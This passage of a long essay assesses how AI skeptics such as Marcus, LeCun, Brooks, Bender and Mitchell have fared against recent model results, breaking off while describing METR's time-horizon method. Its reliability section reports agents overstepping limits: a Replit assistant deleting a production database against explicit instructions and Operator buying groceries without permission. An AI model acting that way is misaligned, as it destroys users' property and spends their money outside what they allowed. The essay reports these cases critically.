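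His strongest evidence for symbolic reasoning comes from outside Claude Code. The follow-up essay describes a Tufts University study in which Timothy Duggan and colleagues tested robot-control models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack one piece at a time without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded in 78% of trials, while the neural models failed every time. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

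In this system, symbolic software does the planning. But the Tower of Hanoi has a few exact rules, which suits a planner well, and Marcus himself noted that the researchers had built their system for this purpose. Most programming tasks begin with a vague request, and nobody has written down the rules for turning it into a good program. Running the same experiment on Claude Code would mean removing its compilers, tests and checks one at a time while keeping the model and its memory unchanged.

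### Astra, AGI and a mistake about markets

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model looked pretty impressive and that several reports suggested it was "a genuine advance". He found it extraordinarily vindicating that Astra's notes on the games in ARC-AGI-3 amounted to symbolic models of them. He called the judgment very tentative because outsiders knew little about how the system worked, and said the key question was how robust the ability would prove.

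This vindication has a different basis from the one in April, because Claude Code's symbols were in software around the model, whereas Astra wrote its own notes. Marcus can consistently welcome both, since he had long argued that intelligence requires symbols and had approved of early attempts to build them out of neural networks. But in 2022 he had criticized the hope that intelligent behavior would emerge purely from large amounts of data and deep learning. If Astra learned to make symbolic models mainly through training, that hope looks more plausible than he allowed. If hand-written code and a network's own notes both count as support for his theory, it is hard to think of a successful system that would count against it.

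Marcus did not concede that AGI had arrived. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 6 September that it had, Marcus replied the same day that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quoted him as saying, "By conventional definitions, Astra still falls short." His own test was a list of ten tasks on which he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a bet at the end of 2024. Fortune (2026) presented the list as a way to make concrete a common definition of AGI, namely AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

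Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. This was a small further concession, since three days earlier he had known of no AI that had succeeded at any. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, accused him of moving the goalposts, because several of the tasks looked more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The accusation is only partly fair. Marcus had settled on the list almost two years before Astra, so he did not invent it to exclude the new model. But few educated adults could complete the list, so it is a poor test of whether a machine has matched an educated adult.

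Marcus was less generous about hybrids in an interview that the Spanish science communicator Gustavo Entrala published on 7 November. He said that every company now surrounded its models with traditional programming but let the public believe that it was only making them bigger. He attributed this to ego and to simple stories attracting money more easily. His charge of concealment is weak because, as the Infobae columnist pointed out, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles on designing harnesses, and Amazon and Google DeepMind openly use the word "neurosymbolic".

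The column also reports Marcus's view that these additions are patches and that the field has to start over. He had always said that Claude Code was only a first step. But in April he called the software a paradigm change, and describing it now as a patch makes it sound much less like a vindication.

His clearest admission of error, made on 13 November in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, was about investors. Since August 2023, Marcus had warned that generative AI might be a financial dud. Now that the shares of several AI companies were falling, he conceded that he had not got everything right, because inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. "I am really surprised that the dance lasted as long as it did," he wrote. The concession covered only the timing of a crash that he still expected. In the same post, he repeated that the systems were unreliable and poor at following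 instructions, and allowed only that there was "an argument that things are improving".

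## Critics who grant usefulness or nothing at all: LeCun, Brooks and Bender

Yann LeCun, Rodney Brooks and Emily Bender have conceded less than Marcus, and none of them thinks that recent events have proved them wrong. LeCun and Brooks accept that language models are useful but doubt that they will lead to human-level intelligence. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, does not accept that they are progress toward intelligence at all.

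### LeCun and the object on the table

LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for that work, objects only to language models as a route to intelligence. In an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that even the most intelligent systems had less common sense than a house cat. He argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because years of watching the world have taught them that a car that goes over a cliff will fall. Without that background, he said, a learning program would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times before it learned not to.

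LeCun's best-known example from the interview is an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. He believed that no text explains this, presumably because it is too obvious to write down. He concluded that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text.

GPT-4, released about fourteen months later, answers the question correctly, as do later models. The test is imperfect because OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images as well as text, and the interview made the question famous enough to appear in later models' training data. But models also answer correctly when someone changes the object or puts it on a tray, so memorization doesn't explain their success. Text probably contains enough about spilled drinks and sliding plates for a model to work out the rest. LeCun's "never" was almost certainly wrong. His broader point could still be right,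 since describing what happens on a moving table is much easier than guiding a robot's hand around one.

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun also admitted he found it surprising that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text". He said he had advocated self-supervised learning for years, which trains a network to predict missing parts of its data, such as the next word, but had not expected it to succeed mainly in language. He had spent at least ten years trying to do the same with video, which turned out to be much harder. He had hoped that a system that could predict a video would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently.

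He was therefore surprised by where his preferred method worked, which concedes less than being surprised that machines had become intelligent. His 2026 admission was also not entirely new, since he had called the method "unbelievably successful" for language in the 2022 interview, ten months before ChatGPT.

### Why LeCun still expects a dead end

LeCun's main argument starts from the difference between words and video. A language has a limited number of words, so a model can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, since each frame contains countless details that the earlier frames do not determine. Some researchers cut video frames into small squares and treat them like words, but LeCun said this "doesn't work that well".

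LeCun thinks a system should ignore the details it cannot predict, as scientists do. The ideal gas law, for example, relates a gas's pressure to its temperature without tracking individual molecules. His proposal, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has two main parts that are trained together. An encoder condenses what the system observes into an abstract representation, and a predictor works out the representation of the missing or future part. However, the encoder can ignore its input and always produce the same output, which makes prediction easy but useless. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes a version for video, V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group published in June 2025.

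LeCun wants such a system to learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. The system could then try out sequences of actions internally and pick one that leads to its goal. He says a pure language model cannot plan like this because it produces one fragment of text after another without searching for a solution. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and choose the best, but he considers this a very primitive form of search and says these systems are no longer pure language models.

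GPT-5's results on planning problems and GPT-6 Astra's on the ARC-AGI-3 games are hard to reconcile with the flat claim that language models cannot plan. But blocks and colored grids have a limited number of possible states, and LeCun already accepts that prediction is manageable in such cases. Success there is only weak evidence that a language model could plan a robot's actions in a kitchen.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. In *Ask HN*, the forum user vessenes summarized his argument this way: a language model can introduce an error each time it chooses the next fragment of text, and these errors grow mathematically out of control, so language models will never stop making things up. Small risks do compound like this, as they do over the steps of a long task, if each error takes the answer irreversibly off course.

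The word "irreversibly" is the weak point in this argument, because models can sometimes recover from mistakes. Claude gave up on several failed approaches before it found its recipe for Knuth's cube, and a coding agent can notice a mistake when a test fails. The argument works better where nothing exposes the mistake, as when a model invents a source that nobody checks. LeCun made a different argument in *Learning Abstractions*. He said that companies pay experts to write example answers for common questions but can never cover the endless rare ones, so a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

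LeCun also compares quantities of data. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that a person would need 400,000 years to read the text that a language model trains on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second. That is roughly 58 trillion bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10¹⁴, so the child has seen about as much data in four years as the model has read. He concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. But the number of bytes alone doesn't establish how much a learner can get from them, because most of what an eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent without any of it.

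Language Log quotes LeCun as saying in a Paris talk that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. His claim is about scaling alone, and since 2024 companies have also trained models to reason and given them tools, memory and images. If one of these systems reached human level, LeCun could say that it was no longer a language model.

LeCun did not tell Manyika what result would change his mind. The nearest thing to a test is in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), an unsigned summary of his January 2026 talk at Davos. It says the industry's work on language models will not produce a robot that can clear a dinner table. If a robot reliably cleared tables it had never seen, using a model that predicts video or actions the way language models predict words, that would be strong evidence against him, provided he had agreed beforehand that such a model was a fair test of his claim.

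LeCun, who left Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, also has a commercial interest in this dispute. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. He expects them to work as diligent research assistants for a long time, even when they solve individual problems better than their human bosses.

### Brooks and his scorecards

Rodney Brooks has worked on AI and robots since 1976, and a company he helped found, iRobot, makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Some predictions say that a thing will happen *by* a certain year and others that it will happen *no earlier than* a certain year. These are some of the ones about AI and robots:

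| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, wide use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot physically helps elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Right, scored early |
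| Dexterous robot hands become generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asked himself whether he had seen language models coming and answered, "No and yes." In 2018, he had predicted that the next big thing would grow out of already published research. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind language models, had appeared in June 2017. He admitted that he had been lucky with the date and had no idea the big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023, he still thought it might be neurosymbolic AI.

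Brooks scored himself generously. He had predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and language models are deep learning, as he explains elsewhere in the same post. He was right that something big would arrive in AI, but it came from the approach he had expected the field to move past.

Brooks has conceded several advances in capability. In early 2023, he wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems, though inconsistent, performed far beyond the old comparisons based on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, he wrote that the test had "evaporated". A forum post, *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, quotes him as writing in May 2025 that language models produce far better and more humanlike language than the chatbots of the previous sixty years. In the 2026 scorecard, he wrote that coding assistants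 had made real progress, though he called programming a narrow field.

His section on what had surprised him since 2018 discusses SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and does not mention language models. The Falcon 9 had launched 46 times by 2018 and 582 times by January 2026, and he had not foreseen anything like that increase.

The one mistake about AI software that he clearly acknowledges in the scorecard is that he expected too much, the opposite of Hofstadter's and Carlini's mistakes. A conversational agent with long-term memory did not arrive by 2025, at least by his standard, which requires a memory of past events and probably a model that keeps updating itself. He suggested, though nobody can test this, that such an agent might have arrived on time without language models, but with worse language.

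Brooks explains the progress of coding assistants much as Marcus does. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a compiler for Apple's M1 chip, it recommended library functions that had plausible names but did not exist. He concluded that language models need software around them to control them, and that more training does not necessarily make them better, whereas "boxing things in does". The ARC-AGI-3 results count against his claim about training, because newer models scored far higher in the same simple harness. Brooks also believes that people mistake an AI's performance for competence. In KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated*, he says he keeps making this mistake himself, trusting confident answers that are completely wrong half the time and losing two or three hours to them.

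Brooks's record is less impressive than his list of correct predictions suggests. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than a certain year fails only if it happens sooner, so a long delay never counts against it. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks called his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic but still expected to mark them "not wrong". Still, these predictions are a fair test of skepticism about speed, the kind people usually accuse him of.

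Brooks has named observations that would count against him, which LeCun has not clearly done. For example, one of his predictions would be wrong if an AI system with the ongoing existence of a mouse appeared in 2028. But he wrote in 2018 that he would need a whole new blog post to explain what he meant by this, and he scores his own predictions. He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but depend on hidden human help. His example is Waymo's driverless taxis. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them blocked intersections while they waited for a person to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The category is reasonable in that case, but a critic could use it to explain away almost any early success.

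Brooks's new predictions for 2026 to 2035 are harder to check. He expects companies to surround language models with a lot of software to control them, and he thinks models that can explain which data led to an answer will be key to avoiding annoying, dangerous or stupid uses. Neither prediction includes a number.

### Why Brooks expects decades

At the start of 2023, Brooks told his readers, "Calm down people," as he recalled that March in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, where he expected valuable tools alongside a lot of damage. In August 2026, he set out his reasons for patience in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He thinks people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds:

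- A research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A gold rush often follows, with major improvements every six months or so.
- Hype can go from almost nothing to the daily business news very quickly, and fade when new hype replaces it.
- Going from a well-made product to mass use usually takes 20 years or more, even for software.
- Reshaping the world's economy takes over 50 years of use on a large scale.

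Brooks argues that the economy may change more slowly than the AI gold rush suggests. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2026, he wrote that Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Software costs nothing to copy, but he argues that many businesses wait to see how it works for others or do not want to change how they operate. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he makes the same case with one of his own research contributions, which took thirty years to start becoming practical.

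This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, but Brooks leaves less room for an exception. When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten the cycle to ten years, someone who appears to be Brooks replied that this was the mistake of believing that "this time is different" and told the reader, "You are wrong." The history of past technologies is a good reason to expect delay, but it can't rule out an exception, and an AI that writes software might help deploy itself. If language models reshaped the economy by the mid-2030s, Brooks's fourth time scale would clearly have failed. He does not propose that test, but it follows from his figures.

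### Bender and Watters refuse the question

Bender disagrees about something more basic than these forecasts. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what people use them to communicate. They illustrated the argument with an octopus eavesdropping on an undersea cable. If they are right, a system that becomes more fluent is no closer to understanding.

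Bender and Koller's argument was about learning from form alone. They allowed that other data, such as pictures or programs that come with tests, might supply some of what form lacks. Many current models learn from both, so the argument rules out less about them than it did about GPT-3.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Bender, Deborah Raji and three other researchers argued that no benchmark can cover every ability, so a high score does not measure general intelligence. The title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. They recommended testing systems on specific, well-described tasks. By this standard, CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, is a better test than the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many specific tests into one measure of general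 capability. Agents have become far better at reproducing research, and Bender's objection does not count against that improvement.

Bender also objects to the term "AI". In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat it as a marketing term that groups unrelated kinds of automation and makes them sound like a single thing that thinks. They prefer to ask what task a system automates, who benefits and who is harmed. Language models have long been useful in tools such as speech recognition, and Bender's approach allows a transcription program to be judged by its accuracy.

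In these works, Bender does not name a score that would persuade her that a system is becoming intelligent, which is unsurprising, since she denies that scores measure intelligence. Her claim about meaning is more open to evidence. Evidence that a model trained only on text had formed internal representations that tracked the things its words refer to, and used them to produce its answers, would count against her more than any exam result.

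The writer Audrey Watters thinks that even Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) noted that the two published a book called *AI Snake Oil* in 2024 and an essay calling AI normal in 2025, and asked what had changed. She denied that AI now works as advertised and suggested that people may simply have become used to false claims.

She objects mainly to the story she hears in the word "normal", in which science and technology move inevitably toward progress and society has to adapt. She draws on *Forces of Production*, David Noble's history of industrial automation in postwar America. Noble argued that scientists and engineers depend on business owners and government agencies for the chance to do their work and try to meet those patrons' criteria, so they do not serve an independent force of progress. Watters concludes that the course of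 AI depends on power and choice, and that people can refuse it.

She acknowledged that her reading might be ungenerous, that Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen the word to push back against hype and predictions of doom, and that she mostly does not keep up with the field. Her contrast between the book and the essay is weaker than it seems. As she noted, the book called only some AI snake oil, so Narayanan and Kapoor could later call AI as a whole a normal technology without changing their minds. They also think institutions greatly influence how a technology spreads, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its course is inevitable.

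Watters makes one claim that measurements could test, that AI does not work as advertised, but she does not say which products or advertisements she means. The rest of her argument does not depend on this claim, because she says AI remains a major social problem whether or not it works. A school could accept every result on ARC-AGI-3 and still decide against using the technology in its classrooms.

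## The dispute over understanding

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has conceded much more than Emily Bender has, but she too doubts that high scores show understanding. She came to the subject by reading Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* while teaching high school mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x* (2021). Much of her research since then has examined how people form a concept in one situation and apply it in another.

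### Mitchell's doubts and her surprise

In 2021 Mitchell told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that AI systems "don't seem to be able to transfer their brilliance to any other domain". Her example was a program that had mastered an Atari game but had to relearn it if the paddle was moved by a couple of pixels. In March 2023 she said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 088*) that GPT-4 was "doing amazing, obviously" on standardized exams, but she questioned what an exam written for people reveals about a language model. Later that year, in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, she and her colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of puzzles and concluded that a "large gap in basic abstract reasoning still remains" between people and the best AI.

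Strogatz interviewed her again for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and asked what had surprised her most. She said a lot had, especially that training on huge amounts of human language and images could bring the field to where it is now. "I never would've dreamed it," she said, a plainer admission of surprise than most of the critics have made.

She did not retract her earlier doubt. When Strogatz read her 2021 remark back and asked whether it was still true, she pointed out that the Atari program was not a language model. She said language models have trained on so much that in some sense "they don't have to transfer anything", and she did not know how to apply transfer to fields like mathematics, where a model may have read nearly everything. This is a fair point about the evidence, but it also protects her earlier doubt from counterevidence,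 because no success can count as transfer if nobody can say what would be new to a model.

Strogatz also asked Mitchell about the unit distance problem, posed by Paul Erdős, which an OpenAI model had recently solved by combining two parts of mathematics in an unexpected way. "I consider that creative," Mitchell said of such combinations. She then recalled a much older program that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas and left a person to pick out the few good ones. She wanted to know how many wrong approaches the OpenAI model had tried and how it had recognized the right one.

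In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for The Yale Review in June 2026, she credited AI with "astounding progress" but denied that models understand language as people do. She based this largely on their odd failures. Researchers at Apple, for example, added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but every model tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. Those models are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

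### A field split in half

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, described two camps. One holds that large models have begun to understand language, since they use it so well in so many situations. The other holds that they cannot understand it, because language describes experiences that a model has never had. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand* illustrates the second view with the word "tickle", which ChatGPT can use in a sentence without ever having felt the sensation. Mitchell and Krakauer cited a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

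Mitchell and Krakauer did not fully side with either camp. They suggested that there may be "different modes of understanding", and that a machine's might differ from a person's. But *Understanding Understanding* (2024) pointed out that they neither defined understanding nor gave a way to measure it. It proposed choosing a range of questions and judging a system by its answers and explanations, so that a system could understand one subject and not another.

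### The octopus

The best-known argument for the second camp is the octopus in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU*. It goes as follows:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A.
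3. The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well, because similar messages have passed through the cable many times.
4. A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks how it works for B. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is. It can write back that this is a great idea, and A may not notice anything wrong.
5. An angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. No earlier message covers this, so the octopus cannot help.

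Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus had learned the form of English without its meaning, and that a language model is in the same position. When they told GPT-2 about the bear and the sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The best reply is that the octopus has seen too little text. People write about what happens to them, so a large enough collection of text contains much indirect information about the world. Representing what bears do and what sticks are good for helps a model predict millions of accounts of bears, sticks and frightened people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, made this case in a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes in her essay, saying that a network trained to predict text is "learning a world model". *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) recommends that students who read Bender and Koller's paper also work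 through the natural counterarguments.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and they still do when someone changes the details, as with LeCun's object on a table. The prediction in the fifth step has therefore failed for language models in general, though not necessarily for models trained only on text.

Besides making the prediction, Bender and Koller tie meaning to what a speaker intends to communicate. By that definition, advice from a chatbot without intentions has no meaning for the chatbot, even if it saves A's life.

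### Right answers and the rules behind them

In December 2024, three days after OpenAI announced o3's scores on Chollet's puzzles, Mitchell published a newsletter post titled "Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?" Her group later examined that question in an experiment that asked o3 and two other reasoning models to explain their answers as well as give them (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*).

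They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023. Like Chollet's test, it uses colored grids, but the puzzles are easier, and each is about one simple concept, such as inside and outside, or same and different. It covers 16 concepts, with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, or 480 grids in total. For every grid, the model had to give the finished output and state the rule in plain English. Members of the team then sorted the rules by whether they used the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or did not fit the examples. Four people sorted a sample independently, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

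Models usually receive such puzzles as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a color. The team also tried pictures, which is how people had seen the puzzles in an earlier study. These are the results with a medium amount of reasoning and the option of running Python code:

| Solver | Correct grids from numbers | Correct grids from pictures | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
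|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | about 7% |

The last column is for models given numbers and people given pictures. On the numeric version, which suited it, o3 did slightly better than people, but it was nearly four times as likely as they were to reach a correct answer with a rule that didn't capture the idea being tested.

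That comparison is less reliable than it looks. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also could not exploit the color numbers, because they never saw them.

When the grids were shown as pictures, the scores understated the models' abilities. In that format, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids but completed only 29.2% correctly, often because it misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. When the grids were given as numbers, the scores overstated o3's ability.

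A model may also state a rule that it didn't use. The team found that the grids matched the stated rules more than 90% of the time, but a rule that the model made up afterward to fit its answer would match too. Mitchell shares Kambhampati's doubts about written reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), she said that it "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model, and the same doubt seems to apply to the explanation in the answer itself. The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran part of the test three times, a model's rule fell into the same group every time in only a little over half of the cases.

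### How a wrong rule gives a right answer

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a single row of colored cells and the answer is the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right with a different rule. It found the numbers that appeared least often, put them in ascending order and took the second one, or the only one if there was just one. These invented rows show how the two rules can agree:

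| Row | Middle cell | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 5 8 (example) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 2 7 2 2 (example) | 7 | 7 |
| 1 4 6 (test) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 1 6 (same test, renumbered) | 1 | 4 |

Both rules fit the examples and solve the test. Suppose that in the test, 1 stands for a blue cell, 4 for yellow and 6 for magenta. Swapping the numbers for blue and yellow would not change the picture, and the middle cell would still be yellow, but Claude's rule would then give blue. The rule depends on the numbers, which the designers assigned arbitrarily.

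Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect, because they account for the examples. But the rules fail when an irrelevant detail changes, and this weakness does not show up in a score on the original test.

In a small follow-up, the team then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public puzzles from the first two versions of ARC-AGI, with each digit replaced by a symbol such as an exclamation mark or an ampersand. The model's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the first version and from 23% to 15% on the second. The team concluded that the model had become too used to the standard numbers, probably from training on similar puzzles. But GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its score on the first version in a notation it had probably seldom met, so most of its ability did not depend on the digits. Some of the loss may also have come from the way the model splits unusual symbols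 into fragments, so shuffling the ten digits would have been a cleaner test.

### New puzzles for newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis of rules on the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of the puzzles by hand. Because the puzzles were new, no model could have memorized them.

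They tested only publicly downloadable models, which excludes the strongest commercial systems. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63% of grids correct. It scored 83% on puzzles about centers but only 33% on puzzles about counting. Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, got 10.5% overall. A rise that large on unseen puzzles is hard to explain by memorization, although the developers may have trained the newer model on puzzles of the same kind.

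Each puzzle had ten test grids, and even the best model solved all ten in fewer than 24% of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to apply a rule consistently. The figure can also be read more favorably. If a model had a 63% chance of solving each grid, and its errors were independent, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. A figure near 24% means that the successes are concentrated in certain puzzles, as expected if the model finds a sound rule for some puzzles and a partial one, or none, for others. Occasional copying errors would also lower the share of puzzles fully solved, even for a model that has found the right rule, because each of the ten grids is another chance for a mistake.

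### Looking inside the network

A model's explanations may be unreliable, but researchers can also examine the numbers inside the network while it works. Mondorf and colleagues did this and found that puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recoloring, removing or moving an object, produce similar internal patterns even when the scenes and exact rules are very different. The models therefore seem to have some general representation of "move an object" that they apply to many puzzles, which counts against the idea that they store a separate trick for each one.

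The patterns did not follow the concepts that ConceptARC was built around. Two puzzles about inside and outside could have very different patterns if one involved recoloring and the other removal. This grouping is not obviously worse than the designers', since a person might also group the puzzles by what has to be done. A more serious limitation is that similar patterns do not prove that the model uses them to produce its answer.

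In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this on a much smaller network, which they trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, although its training data never showed the board. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had formed an internal model of the board from the move lists alone and was using it to predict moves.

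The Othello evidence is close to the kind that would count most against Bender's claim about meaning. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and its moves carry no information about what a player wants to communicate. To answer the octopus argument in the same way, researchers would have to find a language model's representation of the bear, change the size or speed it represents, and see the model's advice change accordingly.

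### What evidence could settle

The dispute is partly about whether a model's abilities will carry over when the case changes, which is a factual question. It is also about what should count as "understanding", and test scores can't help answer that. In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell emphasizes that people have bodies, seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do. If understanding requires all of that, a chatbot lacks it however well it performs. Chen, Grimm and colleagues use the word more loosely in *Machine understanding* and write that language models appear to have some understanding of language.

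The same disagreement arose when a commentary in Nature argued that language models already have general intelligence by the standard we apply to people. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, called this argument circular because engineers had built the models to produce the signals that count as intelligence under that standard. His objection is reasonable for conversation, which a model can imitate, but weaker for a new mathematical proof, which has to be correct whatever the model was built to imitate.

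The factual question can be tested, and Kambhampati has offered a hypothesis that makes it more specific. Asked about the unit distance problem, he told Quanta that "we are in wondrous times", but he suspects that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. If he is right, performance should fall as problems move away from the training data, even when they get no harder for people. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed earlier papers that found such collapses, saying that they tested obsolete models and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He offered no new measurements in the article but said it would be interesting to repeat the tests.

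A decisive test would give people and a leading model the same new puzzles, designed so that the intended rule and the likely shortcuts lead to different answers. It would then change details that should not matter, such as the numbering of the colors. If the model's score fell no more than people's scores did, the charge that it relies on shortcuts would be wrong for that kind of task. If the model's score fell sharply while people's scores held steady, its original score would have been misleading.

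The results are mixed. Claude's recipe for Knuth's problem worked on sizes far beyond those Claude had tried, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without instructions. But disguised names still make planning problems harder for language models, and GPT-5.2 scored lower when the symbols were changed. Abilities now carry over much further than Mitchell's 2021 remark suggested, but changes that would hardly trouble a person can still lower a model's score.

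Mitchell thinks this matters more in some fields than in others. She gave Quanta the example of AlphaFold, a Google system that works even though nobody can spell out the statistical associations it uses to predict the shapes of proteins. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust the systems, including in fields where no program can check the result. Unlike a shortcut in a proof, which will fail when someone checks it, a shortcut in a medical opinion may go unnoticed until it fails for a particular patient.

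## The dispute over reliability

An AI agent can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one, or at the same problem worded differently. A critic can therefore accept that the agent succeeded and still refuse to depend on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to change it. A Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a grocery order without his permission. Both systems were capable of doing what was required, which was to leave the database alone in the first case and to ask before buying in the second.

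### How METR estimates a time horizon

Much of the argument concerns a graph of time horizons from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
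3. It runs the AI agent six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

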